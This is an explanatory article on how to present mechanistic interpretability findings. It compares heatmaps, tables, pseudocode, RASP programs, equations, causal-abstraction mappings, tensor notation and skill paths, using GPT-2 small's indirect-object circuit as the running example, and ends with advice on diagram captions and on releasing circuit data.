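A heatmap of attention heads is a grid with a row for each layer and a column for each head, where the colour of each square shows that head's measured effect. For GPT-2 small, it has 144 squares. Wang and colleagues plotted their path-patching results this way for the sentences about Mary and John. The grid also includes the heads that they nearly selected for their diagram, which has only the 26 they kept.

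The cutoff for including a head in a circuit can be arbitrary. To choose the Backup Name Movers, Wang and colleagues knocked out the Name Movers and kept the heads that had an effect above 2% and didn't belong to another class. They call this choice arbitrary and say that the exact selection makes little difference to the circuit's behaviour. The diagram would omit a head at 1.9% and show one at 2.1% as a full member of its class, while the heatmap would give the two almost the same colour.

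Side-by-side heatmaps can show how a head's effect depends on the experiment. Head 10.7 normally works against the correct name, but its effect became positive when Wang and colleagues knocked out the Name Movers. The direction in which heads 0.1 and 3.0 each push the answer reverses depending on whether their signal enters the S-Inhibition Heads through the keys or the values, but the published diagram uses the same kind of arrow for both routes.

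A heatmap is the best format when the finding is mainly about where the effects are and how large they are. It is also useful alongside any diagram produced by a search. It doesn't show which heads feed into which others, or why a head matters.

A table covers fewer heads than a diagram but has room for the evidence. The table below describes nine of the 26 heads. The last column comes from the minimality test and gives the circuit's logit difference before and after removing each row's head, with some other heads (usually from the same class) already removed.

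| Head | Role | Active at, and reads from | Evidence for the role | Before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 | Name Mover | "to", from "Mary" | Average attention to the right name is 0.59 across the class | 2.26 → 1.91 |
| 9.6 | Name Mover | "to", from "Mary" | Same | 1.91 → 2.11 |
| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | "to", from "Mary" | Copies names with the sign reversed | 3.13 → 4.07 |
| 8.10 | S-Inhibition | "to", from the second "John" | Average attention to that word is 0.51 across the class | 1.01 → 0.24 |
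| 5.5 | Induction | Second "John", from "went" | Among the top five heads for this pattern on random text | 2.12 → 0.97 |
| 0.1 | Duplicate Token | Second "John", from the first | Among the top three heads for this pattern on random text | 1.90 → 0.60 |
| 0.10 | Duplicate Token, doubtful | Second "John", from the first | Fails on random text, but finds repeated names in ordinary text | 1.66 → 0.60 |
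| 4.11 | Previous Token | "went", from the first "John" | Among the top two heads for this pattern on random text | 2.28 → 1.31 |
| 9.0 | Backup Name Mover | "to", from "Mary" | Attends and writes much like a Name Mover | 0.45 → 0.41 |

The doubtful head 0.10 matters a lot. Removing it last from its class lowers the logit difference by 1.06, while removing head 3.0 last lowers it by only 0.45, although 3.0 has the clearer attention pattern. Removing head 9.6 after the other two Name Movers unexpectedly raises the logit difference, but 9.6 still passes the minimality test because the score ignores the sign of the change.

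Readers of a table have to work out how information flows, which is slow with 26 rows. But they can check each row separately, so a table suits people who plan to reuse particular heads or dispute their labels.

### Words and pseudocode

Wang and colleagues also describe the task as an algorithm with three steps:

1. Find all the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs more than once (John).
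3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

Anyone can understand these steps and apply them to a new sentence. They also give the rule for all such sentences, which a diagram can only suggest through its labels. But the steps describe only what is computed, not where in the model, so they would apply equally to a short script or a language model with entirely different heads.

The steps are also tidier than the model. If both names occur twice, step 2 leaves nothing to output, yet GPT-2 small still prefers the right name in about three quarters of such sentences. Pseudocode closer to the experiments would be:

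1. At the second mention of a name, record how far back the first mention is.
2. At the last word, greatly reduce the attention to that earlier position, and slightly reduce the attention to that name.
3. Copy the name that now gets the most attention.

The phrase "how far back" comes from an experiment that the diagram doesn't show. Wang and colleagues replaced the S-Inhibition Heads' output with the output those heads produce on sentences with a longer opening, where both mentions come later but are the same distance apart as before. The logit difference hardly changed, from 3.56 to 3.57. The heads therefore seem to pass on a relative position, though Wang and colleagues say they don't fully understand the signal.

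Pseudocode is the best choice when the rule is simple and the reader mainly wants to predict the model's answers. If each step also includes the head numbers, readers can see where to intervene, and the pseudocode is almost as clear.

### Programs

RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing) is a programming language with operations that resemble a transformer's. Weiss and colleagues introduced it in 2021. A program starts with two sequences, the tokens and their positions. As *TracrBench* (2024) explains, RASP has no loops over the text, because each operation handles all positions in parallel. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) lists five functions:

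| Function | What it does | Nearest part of a transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Select | Marks which positions each position reads from | Attention pattern |
| Aggregate | Averages the values at the marked positions | Output of an attention head |
| SelectorWidth | Counts the marked positions | Attention followed by an MLP layer |
| Map | Applies a function at each position | MLP layer |
| SequenceMap | Combines two sequences position by position | MLP layer |

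#### A program for copying

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extracted programs from ordinary trained transformers. One of their models copies a string in which no letter repeats. Slightly simplified, its program is:

```
previous = aggregate(select(key position == query position - 1), tokens)
answer   = aggregate(select(key previous == query token), tokens)
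output   = answer
```

Here "query" refers to the position that is reading, and "key" to a position it might read from. Suppose the model has to copy "c a b" and has already written the first "c":

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tokens | start | c | a | b | separator | c |
| previous | none | start | c | a | b | separator |

The first line of the program fills in the row "previous". The second line runs at position 6, where the current token is "c", and looks for a position whose previous token was "c". Only position 3 fits, so the program outputs the token there, "a". Once "a" is in the text, the same line finds position 4 and outputs "b". The simplified version omits the special rules for the start marker and the separator, which handle the first letter and the end.

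Induction heads use this same mechanism. Huang and colleagues point out that a standard circuit for the task would need connections from every position, since the letter to copy could be anywhere. It would also apply to only one input length. The program covers every position and length with a single "select".

#### From a trained network to a program

Huang and colleagues first rewrite the whole transformer as a program with a variable for every path through the network. They then use ablation to delete the parts that don't matter, and try to replace the remaining matrices with simple operations such as "equals". They accept a program if, on at least 90% of inputs, it matches the model's predictions at every position that counts.

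Pruning can greatly shorten these programs. For finding the most common letter in a string, a one-layer model became a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer model became one of 16,201,616 lines. Pruning reduced both programs to three lines.

The method worked mostly for models that could handle strings longer than those in training. Huang and colleagues extracted programs for all eight algorithmic tasks that had such models, and for 9 of 14 formal languages (sets of strings that follow exact rules). They had no success with models that failed on longer strings, which they interpret as a sign that those models may have no short program to extract.

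A short program can still have an unreadable line. For brackets nested up to four deep, one line averages the tokens so far, and the next applies a learned function that decides which tokens may follow. Huang and colleagues worked out what this function does from sample inputs. It allows another opening bracket if

share of opening brackets − share of closing brackets < 4 × share of start markers

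After "(", the start marker makes up 0.25 of the tokens, opening brackets 0.5 and closing brackets 0.25. The left side is 0.25 and the right side is 1, so the function allows another opening bracket. For a given depth of nesting, both sides shrink in proportion as the string gets longer, so the comparison still works. This avoids the weakness in Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit, where only the average shrank and the model failed on long lists. But the inequality is the researchers' interpretation of the function, and the program itself contains only learned numbers at that point.

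The method needs a GPT-2-style model whose normalisation steps can be made linear without changing its behaviour much. Huang and colleagues tested it only on small models, each trained on one task. They think a whole language model probably doesn't have a simple program, though parts of it might.

#### Compiled and restricted transformers

Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, compiles a RASP program into transformer weights. Researchers know the algorithm the resulting network uses, so they can check whether a search method finds it. Miller and colleagues compared ablations on a tiny transformer that was also compiled from a program.

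However, compiled transformers differ from trained ones. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that they use hard attention instead of ordinary attention's gradual weighting, and often have more layers than they need. According to *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (2024), Tracr gives many variables one residual stream dimension per possible value and combines two such variables with a table of every pair of values, which has 10,000 entries if each variable has 100 values. A search method that succeeds on a compiled transformer could therefore still fail on a trained one.

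A program that solves a task is also no evidence that a trained model uses it. Weiss and colleagues compared their programs' attention patterns with those of trained transformers. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) reports that the patterns matched only partly for string reversal. *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) adds that RASP allows comparisons between positions that ordinary queries and keys may be unable to make.

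Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) avoided this gap by restricting the model during training. Their Transformer Programs use discrete values and hard attention, so anyone can translate the trained weights into code. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes this as the reverse of what Tracr does. As with weight-sparse transformers, the disadvantage is that the result explains a specially trained model, not an existing one.

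A program is the best format when a behaviour has to work for inputs of any length and every line of the program is readable. The author should report how often the program's output matches the model's.

### Equations

Some networks have many parts that do the same kind of calculation with different constants. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113, giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. They found that it treats numbers as angles and adds them by rotation.

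The network first converts a and b into sines and cosines. It then uses two trigonometric identities to combine them:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

Here w = 2πk / 113, and the whole number k is the frequency, which sets how far around the circle each step goes. A third identity compares the result with each possible answer c:

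cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

This cosine is largest, at 1, when c is the correct answer. The network adds up the cosines for five frequencies, so

logit(c) ≈ sum over k of α_k · cos(w_k(a + b − c))

where each α_k is a constant.

#### A small case

On a clock, the modulus is 12, and with frequency 1 each hour is 30°. To add 10 and 3, the network turns them into 300° and 90°. The cosines are 0.5 and 0, and the sines are −0.87 and 1. The identities give:

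cos(sum) = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

sin(sum) = (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

These are the cosine and sine of 30°, or one o'clock. With only this frequency, the score for 1 is barely higher than the score for 2. A second frequency, at 150° per hour, helps to separate them:

| Candidate answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
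| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The correct answer gets the full score at both frequencies, while the scores for wrong answers partly cancel. The correct answer's lead over the best wrong answer grows from 0.13 to 1.

#### What boxes and arrows would miss

A diagram with attention heads and an MLP layer as nodes would show the two numbers going into the heads, the heads feeding the MLP layer, and the MLP layer producing the answer. It would look the same for a network that had only memorised the sums. A diagram with a node for each of the 512 neurons and each of the 113 answers would have 57,856 arrows in the last step alone. Nanda and colleagues found that ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies, reproduce the weights on those arrows with an error below 0.55%.

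The logit equation is also easy to test. Across all possible inputs and answers, the model produces about 1.4 million logits, and the equation explains 95% of their variance. Replacing the logits with the equation's values reduced the prediction error. Removing the five frequencies lowered the model's performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it.

The equation doesn't show which heads or neurons carry out the computation. Millière and Buckner describe the same result in words, as a composition of rotations. Their description is easier to read, but it can't be used to predict logits.

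#### Later corrections

A good fit to the outputs can still leave the mechanism uncertain. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained a similar network with constant attention and found a different equation. They call Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the Clock and their own the Pizza:

Clock: logit(c) = cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: logit(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

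The Pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles, so it works badly when the points are nearly opposite. On a clock face, 4 + 4 and 7 + 1 both make 8, but the extra factor is 1 for the first sum and 0 for the second, because the midpoint between 7 and 1 is the centre of the circle. A network can compensate by using several circles. For addition modulo 59, Zhong and colleagues' network was 32.8% accurate with one circle and 91.4% accurate with three.

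On single circles from this network, the Pizza equation explained about 99% of the variance in the logits, and the Clock equation about 75%. A reader who saw only the 75% might think the Clock equation described the network fairly well. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) shows that this is a general problem, since each set of formulas explains 81% of the variance in artificial data made from the other. It uses a more specific check, which measures how much the correct answer's logit varies among inputs with the same difference a − b. On this measure, which runs from 0 to 1, Zhong and colleagues got 0.17 for a Pizza network and 0.85 for a Clock network. The networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered* scored at least 0.976, as the Clock equation predicts.

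Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute the distinction between the Clock and the Pizza. They downloaded a network of each kind from Zhong and colleagues and found that in both, the inputs to the first layer of neurons formed a filled disc, as in the Pizza, not the thin circle that the Clock requires. They conclude that the Clock doesn't arise naturally.

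These findings can both be true, because *Grokking Can Be Steered* checks the network's outputs, while the disc is inside the network. Different internal steps can lead to the same output equation. An author should say which quantity an equation describes and whether anyone has tested the equation at intermediate steps.

Researchers also describe the same sinusoidal neurons in different ways. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares the network's method to finding a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In this account, each frequency narrows the answer down to an approximate group, similar to the numbers that share a remainder. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes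 a majority vote in which each neuron casts a biased vote and the combined votes give the right answer.

The equation can also work for other tasks. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) applies it to modular multiplication by writing each number as a power of a fixed base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³. Their product is 3⁵, which is 5, so the network can multiply by adding exponents. A diagram for addition would be hard to reuse this way. An equation is the best choice when a few constants can replace hundreds of similar nodes.

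### A causal model with a mapping

Pseudocode doesn't specify where in the network each step happens, so it can't be wrong about locations. Causal abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues proposed in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), adds these locations. The researcher writes a small causal model of the task and states which part of the network holds each variable. To test this mapping, the researcher changes a variable in the small model, swaps the corresponding activations in the network, and checks whether both give the same answer.

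Wang and colleagues' experiments on the S-Inhibition Heads, described earlier, can serve as an example, although they didn't present them this way. Take a causal model with one variable, D, for the name that occurs twice. The model outputs the other name. The mapping places D in the combined output of the four S-Inhibition Heads at the last word. One swap goes as follows:

1. The main sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". D is John, so the causal model outputs "Mary".
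2. The donor sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". Here D is Mary.
3. In the causal model, keep the main sentence but set D to Mary. The output becomes "John".
4. Run GPT-2 small on the donor sentence and save the output of heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 at "to".
5. Run it on the main sentence, but replace those four outputs with the saved ones. The later layers run normally.
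6. Compare the answers.

Swaps of this kind support the mapping. They changed the average logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, so the network now predicted "John" over "Mary" almost as strongly as it had predicted "Mary" over "John".

But the donor sentence changed both the repeated name and its position. A rival causal model could store in D whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. Other donor sentences separate the two:

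| Donor sentence | If D is a name | If D is a position | Measured logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "When Mary and John …, John gave" | Mary | Mary | 3.55 |
| "When John and Mary …, Mary gave" | John | Mary | 1.77 |
| "When John and Mary …, John gave" | Mary | John | −0.99 |
| "When Mary and John …, Mary gave" | John | John | −3.16 |

A positive value means the network preferred "Mary". The position model correctly predicts the network's preference in all four rows, and the name model does so in only two. Neither model explains the sizes of the values, because the heads send both position and name signals. The values are also averages. A full test would report the share of individual swaps in which the network and the causal model agree.

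This format is one of the most testable because experiments can refute both the algorithm and its location. Causal scrubbing is similar but tests which connections matter. A successful swap doesn't rule out other models, though. In Méloux and colleagues' XOR network, two different formulas passed tests of this kind. The format also doesn't show how the network computes each variable, and swapping four whole heads moves everything they carry, not just D. The format works best when the researcher has a clear algorithm in mind and can name rival versions to test it against.

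### Tensor notation and exact diagrams

Some diagrams look like circuits but contain no selected findings. In tensor-network notation, each shape stands for an array of numbers, and each line from it stands for one of the array's dimensions. Joining two lines means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For example, matrix multiplication is drawn as two shapes with one line between them.

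The activations X of a transformer layer have two lines, one for token positions and one for the numbers at each position. An attention head puts its attention pattern A on the first line and its weights W on the second:

output(i, m) = sum over j and n of A(i, j) · W(m, n) · X(j, n)

Suppose two positions hold the values 4 and 2, the head gives them proportions of 0.75 and 0.25, and W doubles every value. Mixing first gives 3.5, which doubles to 7. Doubling first gives 8 and 4, which mix to 7. The drawing puts A and W on different lines, which makes it obvious that the order doesn't matter. But it shows A as a fixed array, and A depends on the input.

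Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, write a whole layer in this algebra, with ⊗ meaning that the left part acts on positions and the right part on the numbers at each position:

output = (Id + Σ A_h ⊗ W_h + Id ⊗ W_MLP + Σ A_h ⊗ W_MLP·W_h) · X

Id returns its input unchanged, and the sums run over the heads. The four terms are the original input, the heads, the MLP layer, and the heads followed by the MLP layer. These terms alone don't add up exactly to the layer's output, because an MLP layer is nonlinear. For example, ReLU applied to the sum of 3 and −2 gives 1, but applied to each separately it gives 3 and 0, which add up to 3. Chen and colleagues therefore add "compensation" terms for the difference, which is −2 in this example. With these and a term for constant offsets, each layer of GPT-2 small has 29 components that add up exactly to its output.

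Vincent Abbott's *Neural Circuit Diagrams* (2024) draws architectures with similar precision. Lines represent the dimensions of the data, and the diagrams include nonlinear operations, so an engineer can use them to implement the model. Despite the name, these are architecture diagrams, not circuit diagrams in Olah's or Wang's sense. They work well for explaining an architecture or proving that two calculations are equal, but they can't show which head matters for a task.

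### Paths

Researchers can also report complete routes through the network. Chen and colleagues argue that a circuit for a task often includes parts that serve other skills, because ordinary text requires many skills at once. They also argue that testing nodes and edges one at a time can miss parts that depend on each other. Their unit is a skill path, a chain of components such as:

sixth head of layer 1, then its MLP layer → first head of layer 2, then its MLP layer → fifth head of layer 6

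To find the paths for induction, they use ACDC to get a circuit for text where the model has to repeat an earlier pattern. They then get circuits for two altered versions of the text. One represents the other skills the text requires, and the other represents what the model would predict from the last token alone. A path's score is

number of samples where the path is in the first circuit only / number of all samples

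If a path appears only in the first circuit for 60 of 100 samples, its score is 0.6. The score doesn't measure how much the path changes the output. Paths that score above a threshold form the skill graph.

Chen and colleagues found 325 paths for attending to the previous token and 466 for induction. When they removed the paths for a skill, the model almost never produced its original answer. Removing 500 random paths had much less effect. This is some evidence that the skill paths matter, but the comparison favors them, because the team chose them partly for appearing often, and many of the random paths may be rarely used.

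The paths left after this filtering can't reproduce the model's output on their own, so the faithfulness tests for circuits don't apply to them. A list of 466 paths is also hard to read, although a single path is very easy to follow. Paths are most useful when the finding is the order of components, or when a researcher wants to know if one skill builds on another. In the circuit for Mary and John, for example, Chen and colleagues report that the induction paths contain the previous-token paths.

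### Comparing the formats

No format does well in every column, so an important finding usually needs two formats. For the sentences about Mary and John, most readers would learn more from the three-step algorithm and the table of heads together than from the diagram alone.

| Format | Shows the location | States the algorithm | Gives effect sizes | How to test it | Ease of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
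| Node-and-arrow diagram | Yes | Partly, through labels | Only if the arrows have numbers | Ablate what it omits | Easy with a few dozen nodes |
| Heatmap | Yes | No | Yes, for every head | Repeat the measurement | Easy |
| Table of heads | Yes | Partly, through roles | Yes | Check each row | Slow |
| Words or pseudocode | No, unless it names heads | Yes | No | Try new prompts | Easiest |
| Program | Partly | Yes | Only through its constants | Run it beside the model | Easy if every line is readable |
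| Equation | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Compare predicted and real values, then ablate terms | Hard without the mathematics |
| Causal model with a mapping | Yes | Yes | Partly, through the results of swaps | Predict the result of each swap | Moderate |
| Tensor notation | Only within the architecture | Only the architecture's | No | Check the algebra | Hard for beginners |
| Paths | Yes, in order | Partly | Frequency, not size | Remove the path | Easy for one, hard for hundreds |

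## Writing the caption and publishing the data

The main limits of a circuit diagram belong in its caption, because some readers look at the diagram first and may never reach the paragraph that explains what it leaves out. Marshall, Freitas and Jay (2020), in *How Researchers Use Diagrams in Communicating Neural Network Systems*, interviewed 12 people who read papers on neural networks. Three of them, who were short of time, said they start with the diagram to judge whether the paper is relevant to them.

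### How people read diagrams of neural networks

The most direct evidence on how researchers read such figures comes from Marshall, Freitas and Jay, who studied architecture diagrams. There doesn't seem to be a comparable study of circuit diagrams, but similar problems are likely because both kinds of diagram use boxes and arrows.

In the interviews, the researchers showed 12 people six diagrams from 2019 conference papers, without the papers themselves. Nine mentioned unexplained symbols, often with frustration, and ten mentioned the lack of a standard visual language. Ten also said an example input helps.

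People disagreed about how literally to read the diagrams. Some diagrams showed a list of numbers as a row of circles. Of the ten people who commented on this, two thought the number of circles matched the length of the list. One said, "If you have four, it means you have four." Five thought the number was arbitrary or unimportant, and three weren't sure. In the diagram of the sentences about Mary and John, a box with four S-Inhibition Heads means exactly four heads, but someone used to architecture diagrams might see them as a few examples from a larger group, so the caption should give the number.

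Preferences varied just as much. Six people favoured one of the six diagrams and six were against it. Agreement across all six diagrams was 0.094, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The research team already knew all 12 people and didn't check whether they had understood the diagrams correctly.

In *Structuralist analysis for neural network system diagrams*, Marshall, Jay and Freitas (2021) sampled 114 papers from language and machine learning conferences, found 40 diagrams, and had one practitioner record which of 69 features each diagram had. No two diagrams used the same combination of visual features. Directional arrows appeared in 92.5% of the diagrams and dotted arrows in 42.5%. The feature list didn't cover whether a diagram had a key, so the study can't show how many authors explained their dotted arrows.

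The team also wrote guidelines based on the interviews. Several apply directly to circuit diagrams:

- Use one type of arrow for the flow of information, and keep other types for fundamentally different things.
- Use colour only to group things.
- Follow a single example through the whole diagram.
- Show the input and the output.

There is some evidence that the guidelines help. *An evidence-based guidance framework for neural network system diagrams* (Marshall, Freitas and Jay, 2025) reports an experiment in which ten researchers read the guidelines and then edited diagrams of their own systems. For each system, four other participants used one version of the diagram to write down how they thought the system worked, then said which version they preferred. The ten researchers graded these explanations. Marshall and colleagues conclude that the guidelines are usable and useful. But only two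 of the ten diagrams had a caption, so the experiment provides little evidence about how to write one.

In *Number and quality of diagrams in scholarly publications*, Marshall, Jay and Freitas (2021) studied papers from a 2017 conference on computational linguistics and found that those whose diagrams follow the guidelines also get more citations. Citations don't measure understanding, though, and the correlation may exist because authors who take care over their diagrams also write better papers.

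### Two meanings of "position"

In an online discussion of Wang and colleagues' paper, a reader asked what the phrase "writing the position" meant. It could mean that a head sends information about a position, or that it adds its output to the residual stream at a position.

The authors answered that the heads write information about the position of the first "John" into the stream at the second "John". They added that this information was probably the distance between the two mentions, but called their evidence for this quite small.

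The arrows in the redrawn diagram show only where the heads add information. A caption could also describe what they add: "At the second 'John', these heads add information about where the first 'John' is, probably as a distance." The word "probably" matters because an arrow looks equally certain whether it rests on one experiment or ten.

Another question in the same discussion was about the label "IO", for the indirect object. An example that was supposed to repeat the indirect object repeated the other name, and the reader asked whether they had misunderstood the label or this was a typo. It was, and the authors corrected it. The reader could spot the mismatch because the full sentence was there to compare with the label, so it helps to print a complete example beside any abbreviations.

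### What a blank area can mean

Philosophers of science have studied similar problems in diagrams of biological mechanisms. In *Explanation: A Mechanist Alternative* (2005), William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen argue that diagrams help people reason about mechanisms because they show how the parts are organised in space, while text has to introduce them one at a time. But a printed diagram doesn't move, so readers have to imagine the mechanism working.

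Readers who use a circuit diagram to predict a network's behavior can account only for the parts it shows. The diagram for Mary and John leaves out GPT-2 small's first MLP layer, so a reader relying on it would wrongly predict that the model could still answer "Mary" without that layer.

Carl Craver's *When Mechanistic Models Explain* (2006) distinguishes a mechanism sketch, which has gaps, from an ideally complete description, which includes everything relevant to the behaviour. Most models lie somewhere in between. Unless the description is complete, a blank area may be a part that nobody has examined rather than one with nothing relevant in it. Authors can mark a gap with an empty box or a question mark, but they can also hide it with what Craver calls a filler term, a word such as "process" or "encode" that names a step without explaining it. "S-Inhibition" is partly a filler term, because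 it describes the heads' effect, which is to reduce attention to the subject's name, without explaining how they produce it.

The diagram for Mary and John has blanks of several kinds:

| Missing from the diagram | Reason | What the blank means |
|---|---|---|
| An arrow from a head in layer 9 to one in layer 2 | Layer 2 runs first | The connection can't exist |
| The other 118 heads | Wang and colleagues didn't select them after measuring their effects | They seem unimportant for these sentences |
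| The MLP layers | Wang and colleagues concentrated on attention heads | The model needs them, but nobody has explained their role |
| A route from a second "Mary" | None of the sentences had a second "Mary" | Not studied |

Marshall and colleagues warn that readers of architecture diagrams may assume a standard component is present even if the author didn't draw it. If a circuit diagram omits the MLP layers, a reader with this habit could assume they work as usual in the background, while another could conclude that the task doesn't need them.

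The simplest remedy is to draw the unexplained part, for example as a grey box labelled "MLP layers: needed, not explained". This would take little space and prevent both mistakes. The author could then leave blank only the parts that someone has tested and found unimportant.

### What the caption should state

The right-hand column gives wording that a reader could check. The threshold is an invented example, and the other entries describe the circuit for Mary and John.

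| Item | Too vague | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Model | "A language model" | "GPT-2 small" |
| Prompts | "Sentences with names" | "Sentences from 15 templates in which one of two names occurs twice" |
| Unit of each node | "Component" | "One attention head, at the word shown" |
| Meaning of each arrow | "Information flow" | "The head reads from the residual stream at this word" |
| Threshold | "Important edges" | "Edges whose removal raises the KL divergence by at least 0.01" |
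| Share of behaviour recovered | "Faithful" | "87% of the mean logit difference, with all other heads mean-ablated" |
| Parts not examined | No mention | "The roles of the MLP layers" |
| Arrows tested | "Validated" | "Tested from each head to the next group, not to each head in it" |

Here is a caption for the redrawn diagram, assuming that the author has put the three doubtful heads in brackets:

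> **How GPT-2 small chooses between two names.** After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John". The diagram covers sentences from 15 templates with random names. The boxes group 26 attention heads by similar role. The label 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero, and brackets mark heads that fit their group poorly. Key/value arrows come from the word a head reads, while query and output arrows belong to the word where it writes. Arrow thickness has no meaning. With all other heads mean-ablated and the MLP layers running, these 26 heads keep 87% of the mean logit difference between the names. In a separate causal scrubbing test of the arrows, which let signals pass through any MLP layer, 50% remained (standard deviation 57 points). Path patching measured each head's effect on the next group as a whole, not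 on its individual heads. Backup Name Movers are heads outside the other groups whose effect exceeds 2% when the Name Movers are knocked out. The diagram omits the MLP layers, although the model needs the first one. It also doesn't explain why the model predicts a name at all, and it lacks routes that matter when both names occur twice.

This caption gives a cutoff only for the backup heads. The original team could add the rule they used for the other groups.

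It is also much longer than most captions. In the 2021 figure analysis, 60% of the diagrams had captions longer than one sentence, and Marshall and colleagues suggest that the authors may have struggled to fit the content into the drawing. A long caption is reasonable for a circuit diagram because a drawing can't show how someone ran an ablation. If space is short, the numbering of the heads and the 2% cutoff can go in the main text. The caption should still give the scores and mention the missing MLP layers, since a reader can't guess either from the picture.

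### What to release with the figure

A reader who disagrees with the cutoff needs the measurements on both sides of it. Authors should publish:

- a score for every node and edge they measured, including those they left out of the drawing
- a separate mark for nodes and edges that they didn't measure, because an empty cell is different from a zero
- the exact prompts, the altered versions, and the reference inputs for any averages
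- the result for each prompt as well as the average
- the code, with its settings, random seeds and software versions
- an interactive version of the diagram, like those for attribution graphs

The list of prompts should contain only the ones the program used. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) studied how a small chat model refuses harmful requests. They started with 334 pairs of prompts, but their program dropped 69 pairs whose two prompts had different numbers of tokens or otherwise didn't line up. Anyone who repeated the search on the full list would be using different data.

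CircuitKIT, a library from the company Lexsi Labs, automates much of this work. It runs 13 search algorithms and saves the results of each in the same type of file, with the model, task, algorithm, settings and a score for each component. Other people can reload the file without repeating the search, which can save a lot of time with a slow algorithm. On the indirect object task, ACDC took about 55 minutes, while the other five algorithms in the comparison took between 25 seconds and a little over two minutes, including two tests of the result.

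CircuitKIT also turns the file into a standalone web page. Readers can zoom in, point at a node to see its details, and move a slider to change the edge threshold. The score in the caption applies to only one threshold, so readers who move the slider won't know the new circuit's score unless the author publishes scores for several thresholds.

#### Comparing runs side by side

The library can display circuits side by side, for example from different algorithms or random samples of prompts, and show how well their scores agree.

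Seth and colleagues ran six algorithms on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small and compared the 15 highest-scoring nodes from each with 15 heads from Wang and colleagues' circuit. The table shows four of the algorithms. The patching test gives components outside the circuit signals from altered prompts, and the ablation test sets their outputs to zero. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model.

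| Algorithm | Patching score | Ablation score | Published heads found |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 of 15 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 of 15 |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 of 15 |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 of 15 |

The first three are versions of edge attribution patching. CD-T splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and follows both through the network. It did well in both tests but found none of the published heads, and 12 of its top 15 nodes were MLP layers. A diagram of those 15 nodes would look very different from Wang and colleagues'.

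But the circuits that got these scores contain most of the model, not just those 15 nodes, because the algorithms remove only about 30% of the components at the setting in this experiment. CD-T's larger circuit may well include some of the published heads but rank them lower. The table is therefore good evidence that the algorithms rank components differently, but weak evidence that two small, unrelated circuits can both do the task. An author who draws the top 15 nodes has to test those 15 alone, because a larger circuit's score doesn't establish how well the drawn circuit performs.

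The size of the circuits also affects how similar repeated runs look. When Seth and colleagues repeated the EAP-IG search with different samples of prompts, the circuits had an average overlap of 0.80, measured as the number of nodes two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two random selections of 70% of the nodes would have an overlap of about 0.54 (0.49 divided by 0.91), so the search is clearly more consistent than chance, but by less than 0.80 alone suggests. A caption that reports the overlap should also give the share of nodes kept.

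#### Publishing scores without trimming them

Authors should release the original scores even when they fall outside the expected range. In the refusal study's patching test, the circuit recovered 85% of the difference between the model's responses to harmful and harmless requests. When Seth and colleagues set everything outside the circuit to zero, the score was −2.61, meaning the isolated circuit leaned further towards complying with harmful requests than the full model does with harmless ones. If that score were limited to between 0 and 1, it would appear as 0, and readers would think the circuit had merely stopped working.

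These results come from the library's developers, and most use a single random seed. The licence allows free use for research and education but prohibits commercial use, and some readers may not want to install the library. A plain spreadsheet of nodes, edges and scores is therefore worth publishing alongside the CircuitKIT file. The developers describe the file as storing scores for components, but the interactive graph also displays scores for edges, so anyone releasing data this way should check that the file includes the edge scores.
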